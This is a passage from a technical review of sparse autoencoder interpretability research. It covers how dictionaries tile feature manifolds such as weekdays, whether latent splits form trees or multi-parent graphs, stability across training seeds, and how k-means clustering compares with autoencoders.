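Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the argument beyond circles. Suppose a feature fills out part of a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace, and the autoencoder may use at most $k$ latents on it at a time, with $k < d$. They prove that reconstructing every value to within a distance $\varepsilon$ takes at least

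$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

decoder vectors, where $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and how much of the sphere the feature covers. For a circle with one active latent the exponent is 1, so halving the distance doubles the number of vectors, in agreement with the calculation above.

The number of latents needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Ignoring $C$, for an error of a tenth of the radius and one active latent, the bound is 10 in two dimensions, 1,000 in four and 100,000 in six. Allowing two active latents reduces the six-dimensional bound to 100. Once $k$ reaches $d$, a basis of $d$ vectors suffices, or about twice as many if activities can't be negative.

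Even when L0 is generous enough to make splitting unnecessary, an L1 penalty still favors it, because a single latent pointing straight at an activation can represent it with less total activity than several perpendicular latents. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this for activations spread evenly over the sphere. If a dictionary already has a complete basis, adding any new direction inside the subspace lowers the expected loss, provided the penalty isn't too strong and activities are chosen optimally. The proof doesn't apply to TopK autoencoders.

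For TopK they ran an experiment. They made artificial activations by adding four of 256 known features, whose dimensions ranged from 1 to 16, and counted how many latents accounted for 90% of what the dictionary contributed within each feature's subspace:

| Feature dimension | Latents at L0 = 64 | Latents at L0 = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 |
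| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 |

Most entries are close to two latents per dimension, one for each sign. Under the tighter limit, however, the largest feature spread over hundreds of latents. They tiled its subspace inefficiently, and explained variance there fell from 92.6% to 47.1%. The dictionary size was 4,096 in both columns, so L0 alone determined whether the feature stayed compact.

### Do real dictionaries tile?

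If they do, tiling could use up latents that would otherwise find new features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat training as a problem of dividing latents among features. They assume the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it gets $n$ latents. When $\beta$ is small, extra latents keep reducing the loss on a feature even after it already has many.

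If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, both within the range of their rough estimates, doubling the dictionary would increase the number of features found by only about 62%. A single manifold can limit the number of features found if it is common enough. In one simulation, where the most frequent feature was a manifold and all the others were ordinary directions, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

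Michaud and colleagues' own experiments give the best reason to doubt that this happens. ReLU autoencoders did tile a circle of fixed radius, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents. But when the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders used about two latents per dimension and gained nothing from more. JumpReLU autoencoders behaved the same way. Michaud and colleagues consider a varying radius more realistic, and the weekday circle found by Engels and colleagues does vary in radius, so its overall shape is closer to a cone.

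A likely reason is that these latents fire on one side of a flat boundary. A latent with a threshold of 0.9 along its direction fires within 26° of that direction at radius 1, within 63° at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5, so it can't pick out the same narrow arc at every radius. This explanation wouldn't apply to TopK autoencoders, because without biases their latents compete by angle alone.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope, where densely packed tiles should have nearly parallel decoder vectors, but few latents did. In one dictionary of 262,000 latents, when a live latent had a neighbour with cosine similarity above 0.97, that neighbour was dead. This is evidence only against very fine tiling. Tiles spaced evenly around a circle have neighbours at 0.97 or above only when there are at least 26 of them, while seven tiles, one for each day of the week, would have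 neighbours at 0.62.

Coarser tiling seems to be common. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace and fires on every value of the feature. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own region and the regions barely overlap. In *dilution*, which lies between them, many partly redundant latents cover overlapping regions.

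Researchers trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and checked how many latents it took to reconstruct features such as colour, temperature and age. The reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions each feature occupies, so they concluded that current autoencoders dilute manifolds. For the days of the week, single latents covered regions around particular days. In similar tests on artificial manifolds, the autoencoders captured the manifolds best at an L0 of about 4 and did worse above and below it, so raising L0 helps only up to a point.

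For the years, most of the autoencoders instead had latents for the final digit, each firing on every tenth year, and others for the decade. Ten of each can identify any year in a century, which would otherwise take a hundred latents covering one year each. An autoencoder can therefore represent what looks like one long curve as a combination of two factors, the decade and the final digit.

### Latents with several dimensions

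The problem comes from giving each latent a single direction, so Dalili and Mahdavi give each one several. Their subspace-aware autoencoder (SASA) arranges decoder vectors in groups that activate together. For each activation, it keeps the groups with the strongest response and lets every coordinate inside them vary freely. Describing a position on a circle therefore takes one active group, regardless of how many coordinates are needed. A penalty also shrinks dimensions that a group doesn't need. They prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution uses one group for the whole feature.

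An experiment on GPT-2 Small compared 4,096 groups of six vectors, with 20 groups active at a time, to ordinary autoencoders that had the same number of decoder vectors and the same L0 of 120. It tested whether one group, or up to six ordinary latents, chosen for detecting a family such as weekdays or countries, could also be used to predict which member of the family the text mentioned.

| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary autoencoder |
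|---|---|---|
| Member identified, six decoder vectors | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Member identified, 24 decoder vectors | 94.8% | 86.7% |
| Absorption in concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Prediction score with reconstructed activations | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The gap in the first row halves when both methods can use more vectors, so the ordinary dictionaries had much of the information but spread it over more latents. The last two rows show the drawbacks. Reconstruction is slightly worse, and a group that covers all the weekdays is harder to describe than a latent for Mondays. In Mistral 7B, one group contained all twelve months in calendar order. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) instead uses latents that are quadratic functions of the activation and can combine to describe curved shapes.

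These results show that some splitting is avoidable. The groups may still not match the network's own features, because a group of six vectors could hold several related features that share a subspace.

### Telling the causes apart

An observed split shows that the activations behind a broad latent vary enough, at that dictionary size and L0, to be worth more latents. It doesn't show what kind of variation this is. The possible causes differ in what they predict beyond the split itself:

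| Cause | Same distinction under unrelated parents | Activations between the children | Effect of moving gradually from one child to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Usually absent | Few | Abrupt |
| Independent factors with separate values | Present, with the same offset | Few | Abrupt |
| Manifold | Usually absent | Many | Gradual |

The first column gives a test for crossed factors. Once the decoder vectors are scaled by their latents' typical activities, the difference between "red in French" and "red in English" should match the difference between "blue in French" and "blue in English". A stronger test is to add that difference to activations for English "blue" and see whether the model switches to French. If it does, the network uses language separately from colour, and the composite latents hide this.

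Engels and colleagues propose two statistical measures. The separability index tests whether some rotation makes two coordinates of a feature independent, as latitude and longitude are. The mixture index tests whether a large share of the points lie near a line, as happens when the feature is really a set of mutually exclusive categories. Weekdays ranked 9th among 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 latents as a candidate for being neither separable nor a mixture. But the weekday points sit only at the corners of a heptagon. No straight line passes through more than two corners, so seven separate states can be classed as a non-mixture as easily as a continuous ring can.

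Bhalla and colleagues use firing patterns instead. They fit a model with a term for how often each latent fires and a coupling for each pair, which measures the association between the two latents after controlling for all the others. Captured manifolds should have positive couplings, shattered ones negative couplings, and diluted ones a mixture. In a small comparison with three latents for each of three features, the couplings grouped the latents correctly, while similarity between decoder vectors did not. The couplings still can't distinguish tiles from real categories, because latents for mutually exclusive categories also avoid firing together.

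In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the last two columns of the table on weekdays. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days and moved activations around it in equal steps. In an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. When they excluded the weekday words from the output, this pattern was weaker but still present.

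Gupta and colleagues also looked for text that would fill the gaps between days. Across thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday, activations for the same day were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which would have shifted any weekday in the same way. After they removed this shift, seven clusters remained. Phrases such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved activations towards the centre of the ring rather than along the arc from one day to the next.

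On this evidence, the seven weekday latents that replaced a single latent in Bussmann and Leask's work correspond to seven real states, even though those states are arranged in a circle. Weekdays are a favourable case for that result because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous features such as colour to future work.

Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shift a weekday towards its neighbours, as if position within a day's arc represented the time of day. But Gupta and colleagues found that clock times cause shifts of at most 6.3°, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy", while adjacent days are 44° to 60° apart. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move off the ring changed it by one to two hours. Time of day therefore lies almost entirely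 outside the plane of the weekdays. This suggests that a latent for Monday mornings would combine two factors, day and time of day, rather than represent a smaller piece of the circle.

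## Do the splits form a tree?

A latent for Monday mornings would belong under both "Monday" and "morning", but in a tree it could have only one parent. So whether splits form a tree depends on how common such cases are, which researchers can estimate by recording when latents fire.

### What a tree requires

Let $F_i$ be the firing set of latent $i$. For a parent latent $p$ with children $c_1, \dots, c_r$, the definition of splitting in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* becomes

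$$F_p \approx F_{c_1} \cup \dots \cup F_{c_r}, \qquad F_{c_i} \cap F_{c_j} \approx \varnothing.$$

Over a large sample of tokens, this comes to three conditions on frequencies:

| Condition | What to measure | Value in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Share of a child's tokens on which the parent fires | Near 100% |
| Separation | Share of a child's tokens on which a sibling fires | Near 0% |
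| Coverage | Share of the parent's tokens on which some child fires | Near 100% |

Suppose a broad latent fires on 1,000 tokens, and three narrower latents fire on 500, 300 and 150 tokens. The broad latent also fires on 490, 290 and 150 of those tokens, respectively, and no two of the narrower latents fire on the same token. Containment is then 98%, 97% and 100%, and coverage is 93%.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) measure containment and coverage within a single dictionary. They don't expect full coverage, because a parent concept can appear in a form for which the dictionary has no child. They also don't require separation. Absorption can make containment misleadingly low in this setting.

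A whole dictionary can't form one tree if many latents are active at once, because any two firing sets in a tree that share a token must be nested. If 50 latents fire on the same token, their firing sets would have to form a chain of 50, each inside the one before. A dictionary could more realistically form a forest, a collection of separate trees whose firing sets overlap freely between trees.

High containment doesn't guarantee a real parent either. *Tree SAE* describes a latent that fires on 20% of tokens and has no discernible meaning, yet most of the narrower, interpretable latents were perfectly contained in it. Another latent fired mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but one of its apparent children fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent also fired weakly on those words.

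To exclude such cases, *Tree SAE* adds a test of direction. It trains a linear probe to detect when the child fires, and uses the probe's direction $d^*$ to calculate

$$\min(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p),$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder vectors of child and parent. The score is high only if both vectors point towards the child's concept. The political latent scored much lower than two real children of the time latent.

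Nested firing sets can appear even in data without any hierarchy. One experiment in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* uses overlapping clusters in a plane, none of which is a subcategory of another. For each cluster, it finds the region where all the latents covering that cluster are active. The regions for inner clusters contained 92–95% of the neighbouring clusters farther out, while the regions for those outer clusters contained 70–73% of their inner neighbours. This lopsided nesting came from where the latents' boundaries fell.

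### Merging does not rule out clustering

Bricken and colleagues noticed that latents can merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next. Merging rules out a tree, because in a tree every narrow latent has a single origin. Merging is still compatible with clustering, because separate k-means solutions need not be nested, as the example with the numbers 1 to 6 showed.

Finer clusters don't always nest inside coarser ones, even when the points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. The best two clusters meet at 1/2, and the best three meet at 1/3 and 2/3, so the middle cluster takes a sixth of the line from each of the two older clusters. In general, $n$ clusters have boundaries at multiples of $1/n$, so a finer clustering nests inside a coarser one only if its number of clusters is a multiple of the coarser one's. Going from two clusters to four, for example, gives a tree.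 A new cluster that merges parts of two older ones is therefore evidence only against methods that preserve older boundaries, such as bisecting k-means.

However, a clustering that assigns each point to one cluster can't reproduce every kind of merging. The middle cluster takes half of its points from each older cluster, and these shares must add up to 100% because every point was in exactly one older cluster. Nearly every input that activates a latent for Monday mornings could also activate both an older latent for Mondays and an older one for mornings, so its shares would add up to nearly 200%.

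Bricken and colleagues' overlap measure can't distinguish these cases, because a partial overlap is enough for a link. The middle cluster would be linked to both older clusters, just as a latent for Monday mornings would be linked to both its parents.

### Latents with several parents

Grandien and colleagues looked for parent latents in autoencoders trained on image embeddings from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They linked latents with high containment, then removed every link that a longer path already implied, such as a direct link to a grandparent. For an ordinary TopK autoencoder, the resulting graph averaged 2,120 latents and 3,011 links. A forest of that many latents has at most 2,119 links, so the graph had at least 892 too many to be a forest.

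Counting links one at a time can exaggerate the number of parents, since two apparent parents may be near copies of each other. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, instead test all the parents of a child together. A set of parents $P$ for child $c$ must meet four conditions:

- All the latents in $P$ are active together on most of the child's tokens.
- Their combined contribution to the reconstruction resembles the child's contribution.
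- The resemblance is clearly better than for any smaller subset of $P$, or for any other candidate set of the same size.
- Adding the child to its parents improves the reconstruction, so that the child isn't redundant.

They measure resemblance on tokens where the child is active, with the score

$$S(c, P) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|z_c d_c - \sum_{p \in P} z_p d_p\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|z_c d_c\|^2}.$$

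For example, let the child contribute $(2, 2)$ and two parents contribute $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. Each parent alone leaves a squared error of 4 out of 8, for a score of 0.5, while the two together score 1. Adding a third latent that contributes $(1, 0)$ would lower the score to 0.875, so it would not count as a parent.

This score favours composite latents, whose decoder vectors include the directions of their parents. In a purely additive hierarchy, the child's vector would contain only the perpendicular offset from its parent. If their contributions had equal length, the parent would score $1 - 2/1 = -1$, below the score of 0 for having no parent. A latent that has no parents by this test may therefore still belong to a hierarchy.

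Shen and colleagues use the graph to guide further training of the dictionary, then build the graph again and repeat. On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with 30,718 live latents and about 50 active per token, they ended with the following structure:

| Position in the graph | Latents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No parents or children | 19,912 | 64.8% |
| Children but no parents | 3,715 | 12.1% |
| One parent | 5,421 | 17.6% |
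| Several parents | 1,670 | 5.4% |

Of the 7,091 latents with at least one parent, 23.55% had more than one. The longest chain contained nine latents, far too few for a single tree.

The guided training produced much of this structure. In the initial dictionary's graph, only 3,125 latents had parents, less than half the final number. But the share with several parents was already 25%, so the guided training did not create that pattern.

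Shen and colleagues then tested on new text whether each relation still predicted when the child fired, whether the child still improved the reconstruction, and whether a language model judged the relation meaningful. In their dictionary, 69.6% of the sampled relations passed all three tests. In an ordinary dictionary searched for parents in the same way, 40.6% passed, and only 32.6% of the relations with several parents passed the prediction test. Many apparent cases of multiple parents in ordinary dictionaries may therefore be unreliable.

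One of the better-supported cases is a latent that fires on references to the appellant in a lawsuit. It has three parents, which fire on appellate expressions, on words such as "appeal" (including non-legal uses), and on terms for the parties in litigation. All three parents fired on 442 of the 484 tokens where the child fired, or 91%. They fired together on only 448 of 4.9 million tokens, so the child almost coincides with their intersection.

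These three firing sets can't belong to one tree. If they were nested, all three parents would fire together wherever the narrowest one fired. The child was active on at most 38% of any parent's tokens, so the narrowest parent must have fired on at least about 1,150 tokens, but the three fired together on only 448. A flat clustering can't produce this arrangement either, because the percentages of the child's tokens that fall within each parent add up to more than 270%, and separate clusters would limit the total to 100%. Shen and colleagues picked the example because it was easy to interpret, so it shows that such latents exist but not how typical they are.

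*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* tests whether latents preserve known hierarchies. Words that start with "st" are a subset of words that start with "s", so the corresponding latents should also be nested. For each concept, the paper finds the narrowest latent that fires on at least 70% of the examples. Across 36 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 58,104 pairs of nested concepts, the latents' firing sets were strictly nested in only 0.8% of pairs. In 39%, both concepts led to the same latent, and in 29% the two firing sets were not nested at all.

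In the failures, latents for a letter often also fired on words with that letter in second place, so words starting with "tw" fell under both "t" and "w". The "w" latent was the narrower one, which put "tw" in the wrong branch. The latents that absorb cases from a letter latent were almost never subsets or supersets of it, and about half of their tokens didn't begin with the letter. For example, a latent for the fragment "st" also fired on "estanding". This is clear evidence that the autoencoders did not copy the tree of spellings, although spelling is a special case and they may copy other hierarchies better.

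### Components shared between latents

Another way to look for multiple parents is to decompose the decoder vectors. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder vectors of a first one, treating each vector as an activation. If a vector is a sum of simpler parts, this meta-autoencoder should find them. The first autoencoder was a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, and the meta-autoencoder had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each vector. Each meta-latent was therefore active for about 85 vectors on average.

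A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby had parts for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

A latent can have several parts and still fit into a tree. In a purely additive hierarchy, a meta-autoencoder could find separate "animal", "mammal" and "dog" parts in the vector for "dog", and the latents with the "mammal" part would be a subset of those with the "animal" part. The parts for science and for a capital E are unlikely to be nested, because many scientific terms don't start with E and many words that start with E aren't scientific. The latent for Einstein has both parts, as expected if it combines independent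 properties.

A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled latents from a dictionary of similar size trained directly on GPT-2. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part's vector with that of the most similar latent in that dictionary and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction was only slightly worse. The latents of a large dictionary are therefore partly sums of latents that a small dictionary might learn.

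But the meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. The experiment also doesn't test whether GPT-2 uses the parts separately, although Chanin and colleagues ran such a test for first letters. A sparse autoencoder is trained to break any data into parts, so the readable descriptions are better evidence than the breakdown itself.

### Families that look like trees

Some groups of latents do come close to a tree. O'Neill and colleagues looked for what they call feature families in their autoencoders for scientific abstracts. A family has a broad parent and several narrower children, all from the same dictionary. They considered only latents that a language model could label reliably, and found the families as follows:

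1. Count how often each pair of latents fires on the same abstract, as a share of one latent's total, and drop weak links.
2. Keep the strongest links that connect the latents without forming a loop.
3. Direct each link from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less often.
4. Remove the parents and repeat, to find finer or overlapping families.

The second step produces a tree whatever the data look like, so the shape of a family proves nothing by itself. A better test is whether children fire with their parent more often than with one another. O'Neill and colleagues report the ratio between these two frequencies:

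| Active latents | Dictionary size | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,072 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| 32 | 6,144 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 9,216 | 6.9 | 1.2 |

The astrophysics families fit the separation condition fairly well, but in the largest machine-learning dictionary, siblings fired together almost as often as parent and child. Even high ratios of parent–child to sibling co-firing need some caution, because a parent that fires ten times as often as each of its children would give a ratio of 10 if all the latents fired independently. Only 23–41% of latents, depending on the dictionary, belonged to a family that a language model could describe and recognise reliably.

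Clusters of decoder vectors also suggest families. Density-based clustering is useful here because it groups vectors in crowded regions and can leave out isolated ones. Gradually raising the required density breaks large groups into smaller ones, which gives a partial tree. The tight clusters in Bricken and colleagues' plot of decoder vectors are groups of this kind. Leask and colleagues found that, for pairs of GPT-2 latents with a decoder similarity above 0.5, the similarity of the vectors closely tracked the similarity of the activities. A cluster of vectors is therefore some evidence about firing, but it doesn't show which latent contains which. The latents for the seven weekdays would form a cluster whether or not the dictionary also had a latent for weekdays in general.

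Containment gives more direct evidence of partial trees when the parent is narrow enough. For each latent, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* finds the narrowest other latent that fires on at least 70% of the first one's tokens. When this parent fired on less than 1% of all tokens, it represented a broader category in 70% of cases, such as news media above Reuters and CNN. But 87% of latents had only a very broad parent. Some of these broad parents may contain other latents simply because they fire so often, like the meaningless latent in *Tree SAE*.

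In images, a branch can follow human categories quite loosely. Grandien and colleagues found a latent for birds with a child for chickens, which in turn had children for roosters, hens and eggs. Angels were also grouped with the birds, probably because of their wings. Another latent had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables below it. These have no visual feature in common, but CLIP learned from captions, and "pool" can refer to both swimming and billiards.

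### Forcing the dictionary into a hierarchy

If activations had a tree structure, an autoencoder designed as a tree might reconstruct them better and have more meaningful latents. Researchers have tried several such designs. Matryoshka autoencoders use nested training, as do the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. *Tree SAE* goes further by assigning every latent below the top level to one parent. A child can fire only when its parent does, so containment is always 100%. During training, the method moves dead latents to parents whose activations still have large errors.

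Shen and colleagues compared these designs with an ordinary autoencoder and their own on Gemma 2 2B:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Explained variance | Absorption | Relations passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0 | 0.668 | 51.4% | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka, one parent each | 50.0 | 0.680 | 12.7% | 22.4% |
| Tree SAE | 40.8 | 0.663 | 5.1% | 18.8% |
| Several parents allowed | 50.1 | 0.670 | 9.2% | 69.6% |

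Explained variance hardly differs, so a code with a strict tree can fit the activations, but the fit gives no reason to prefer it to a code with several parents per latent. The last column favours the design by Shen and colleagues, because its training rewards the kind of relations the tests measure. By its own criteria, *Tree SAE* found substantially more parent–child pairs than earlier autoencoders, so its low figure here partly reflects different criteria for a good pair.

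Grandien and colleagues tested an even stricter design in their image experiments, with 361 broad latents that each had 16 children, forming a perfect forest. The children were almost never more specific than their parents, and many had no clear meaning. So a design can guarantee the right firing pattern without finding any real hierarchy.

The depth of the hierarchy also depends on the training method. In the ordinary TopK graph, 80 of 2,120 latents were at the third level or deeper. A Matryoshka autoencoder with nested dictionary sizes had only 2 of 1,012 latents at that depth, while one with nested limits on the number of active latents had 1,147 of 3,341. All three used the same CLIP embeddings, so the embeddings alone don't determine the number of levels. Even when a parent and child were both active, the parent's activation tended to be weaker when the child's was stronger. Grandien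 and colleagues call this a soft form of absorption and found that the Matryoshka designs remained susceptible to it.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel et al., 2025) imposes less structure by using matching pursuit, an older algorithm, as the encoder. The algorithm picks the latent whose decoder vector best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. After each step the remainder is perpendicular to the vector just used, so the next latent describes something that vector did not capture. This suits a hierarchy in which each child is its parent plus a perpendicular offset.

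Costa and colleagues tested a matching pursuit autoencoder on synthetic data with a tree structure, in which vectors at different levels were perpendicular but vectors at the same level could overlap. It recovered both patterns, but the other autoencoders they tried, including a Matryoshka autoencoder, did not. So an ordinary dictionary may fail to show a tree even when the data contain one.

However, matching pursuit doesn't prevent absorption in every dictionary. In the earlier example, the parent $p$ and its offset $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors. If the dictionary contains $p$ and the composite $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, then on the activation $p + c$ the composite has an inner product of 1.41 and the parent only 1. The algorithm picks the composite first, which leaves no residual, so the parent latent doesn't activate. The method helps only if the trained dictionary contains the offset instead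 of the composite.

Grandien and colleagues could not build any hierarchy by containment from a matching-pursuit autoencoder on CLIP embeddings, because latents with similar vectors rarely fired together. This is weak evidence about the data, because the encoder itself discourages the overlap that containment measures. Subtracting one latent's contribution leaves less for a similar latent to reconstruct.

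### Retraining with another random seed

If a tree of latents reflects the network, training again on the same data should recover roughly the same tree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the latents themselves reappear across training runs. They trained nine TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

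The latents in each pair of runs were matched one to one to maximize average similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared only 42% of their latents, and about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. For a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30%. Some of the unmatched latents had a clear meaning, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

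The overlap between runs fell as dictionaries grew. It also fell when more latents could be active. Absorption is more common at low L0, so it is unlikely to be the main cause. Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty were more stable. The L1 penalty and smaller size of the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared may explain why 94% of latents had a match.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that finding features is best viewed as dividing activation space into categories that can be hierarchically divided further. Their results show that the space can be divided in many ways, just as k-means reaches different solutions from different starting points. But they didn't test whether the categories are nested.

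Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent had a match in the other runs. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% had one in at most 5%. Training for longer lowered the share of these unstable latents to about 8%, where it levelled off. When they repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, so the stable latents in the trained model reflect something it learned.

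The training method again made a large difference. With an L1 penalty and 62 active latents, only 0.3% of latents were unstable. However, explained variance was 0.833, compared with 0.892 for the TopK autoencoders with 64 active latents. An analyst who wants a reproducible hierarchy may therefore have to accept worse reconstruction.

Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. The unstable ones more often responded to surface patterns, such as a particular string of letters. This fits a tree whose broad branches are reproducible and whose fine divisions are not. However, a latent's firing rate is only a rough guide to its place in a hierarchy.

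Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents from different runs span much the same subspace, even though the individual vectors differ. They reproduced this effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a shared plane. The autoencoder recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but it recovered those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. It can divide the plane in many equally good ways, just as it can divide a circle into arcs. In GPT-2, though, the unstable vectors effectively fill about 60% of the dimensions, so they aren't confined to a few small families with fixed parents.

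Links between latents are probably less stable than the latents themselves, because a link can reappear in another training run only if both of its latents do. If 42% of latents reappear independently, both members of a pair reappear only 18% of the time. Broad parents may reappear more often, since latents that fire often tend to be more stable. Grandien and colleagues found almost the same number of latents and links in their TopK graphs across three seeds, and concluded that the structure isn't sensitive to the training run. But they compared only totals, and latents can have quite different parents in two graphs of the same size.

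## How do plain clusters compare with sparse autoencoders?

If a sparse autoencoder mostly divides activation space into regions, an ordinary clustering algorithm should do much the same thing with far less compute. Several researchers have tested this by clustering activations and scoring the clusters on the measures they use for latents. Clusters often score nearly as well as latents and sometimes better, but some of these measures are not very informative about either method.

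### Reconstruction with one cluster per activation

In *StefanHex's Shortform*, Stefan Heimersheim compared k-means with sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M. K-means, which assigns each activation to a single cluster (an L0 of 1), explained 72–87% of the variance in the activations. The most basic autoencoders of the same size did about as well, while better ones often exceeded 90%.

Heimersheim's published code covers two layers, uses 4,096 or 16,384 clusters, and tests the centroids on activations not used to fit them. Some runs used only 100,000 activations for fitting, or about six per centroid with 16,384 clusters, while others used a million. He also tried two variants closer to an autoencoder. Keeping only each centroid's direction and letting the activation set the length did slightly better than plain k-means. Removing the top principal components and clustering the remainder did about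 as well as the simplest autoencoders.

Heimersheim's first version put k-means at up to 90%, which only autoencoders with more than 100 active latents matched. That comparison mixed two definitions of explained variance. He had divided the total error by the total variance, as in the formula given earlier. The published autoencoder scores instead divide error by variance for each activation separately and then average the ratios:

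$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2}{\|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

Suppose one activation has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 4, while another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.8. Dividing the total error by the total squared distance gives 1 − 4.8/101, or 95%. Averaging the two ratios gives 1 − (0.04 + 0.8)/2, or 58%, because the badly reconstructed activation near the mean counts as much as the distant one. The 72–87% range comes from the corrected comparison, which divides the totals for both methods.

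Joshua Engels tried to reproduce Heimersheim's result and at first got only 60% on Pythia. On GPT-2, k-means with 3,072 centroids explained about 87% of the variance, roughly the same as an autoencoder with four active latents. An autoencoder with 32 active latents explained about 95%. Engels described the GPT-2 numbers as provisional, but they broadly match Heimersheim's. In both, a single cluster label explains most of the variance, and an autoencoder with many active latents explains more.

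Heimersheim concluded that his result is not evidence for or against sparse autoencoders. A good score for k-means doesn't show that activations fall into clusters, because k-means can also divide data without clusters. As a check, he ran the clustering on random data and tentatively reported 70–85%, warning that he hadn't checked the code.

That figure can't be right for random data with equal variance in every direction. For such a Gaussian cloud in $n$ dimensions, a label of $R$ bits can explain at most $1 - 2^{-2R/n}$ of the variance of new points. With 16,384 clusters, $R$ is 14, and Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so the limit is under 4%. Random data could reach 70–85% if most of its variance lay in a few directions, because the clusters would then only have to divide those directions into intervals. An informative control would use random data with the same variances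 and correlations as real activations. If k-means did equally well on that data, its score on real activations would reflect their uneven spread rather than any grouping.

### A score that one direction can dominate

Real activations are extremely uneven. In many language models a few tokens, often the first in a text, have activations far larger than all the others. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance lies along the single direction that accounts for most of it. They then scored TopK autoencoders with 64 active latents on everything outside that direction:

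| Model | Variance along the main direction | Explained variance, overall | Explained variance, outside the main direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 78% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 82% | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 99.6% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% |

The Pythia-70M activations come from one of the two layers that Heimersheim clustered. A method that reproduced the main direction perfectly and ignored everything else would score 82% there, which is within the range he found for k-means. If k-means did reproduce that direction perfectly, its best score of 87% would mean it explained about 28% of the rest, whereas the autoencoder explained 89% of the rest with 2,048 latents. This comparison is rough because Delisle and Tan used Wikipedia text and Heimersheim used web pages, where the main direction may account for more or less than 82%.

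Clusters capture this kind of variance well. If a few tokens lie close together and far from all the others, giving them their own centroid removes most of the total error, wherever the other centroids are. Heimersheim's code keeps every token position, including the first, so some of the success of k-means probably comes from separating extreme tokens from ordinary ones. Engels's scores on GPT-2 are both below 97%, so he may have left such tokens out or used a different layer.

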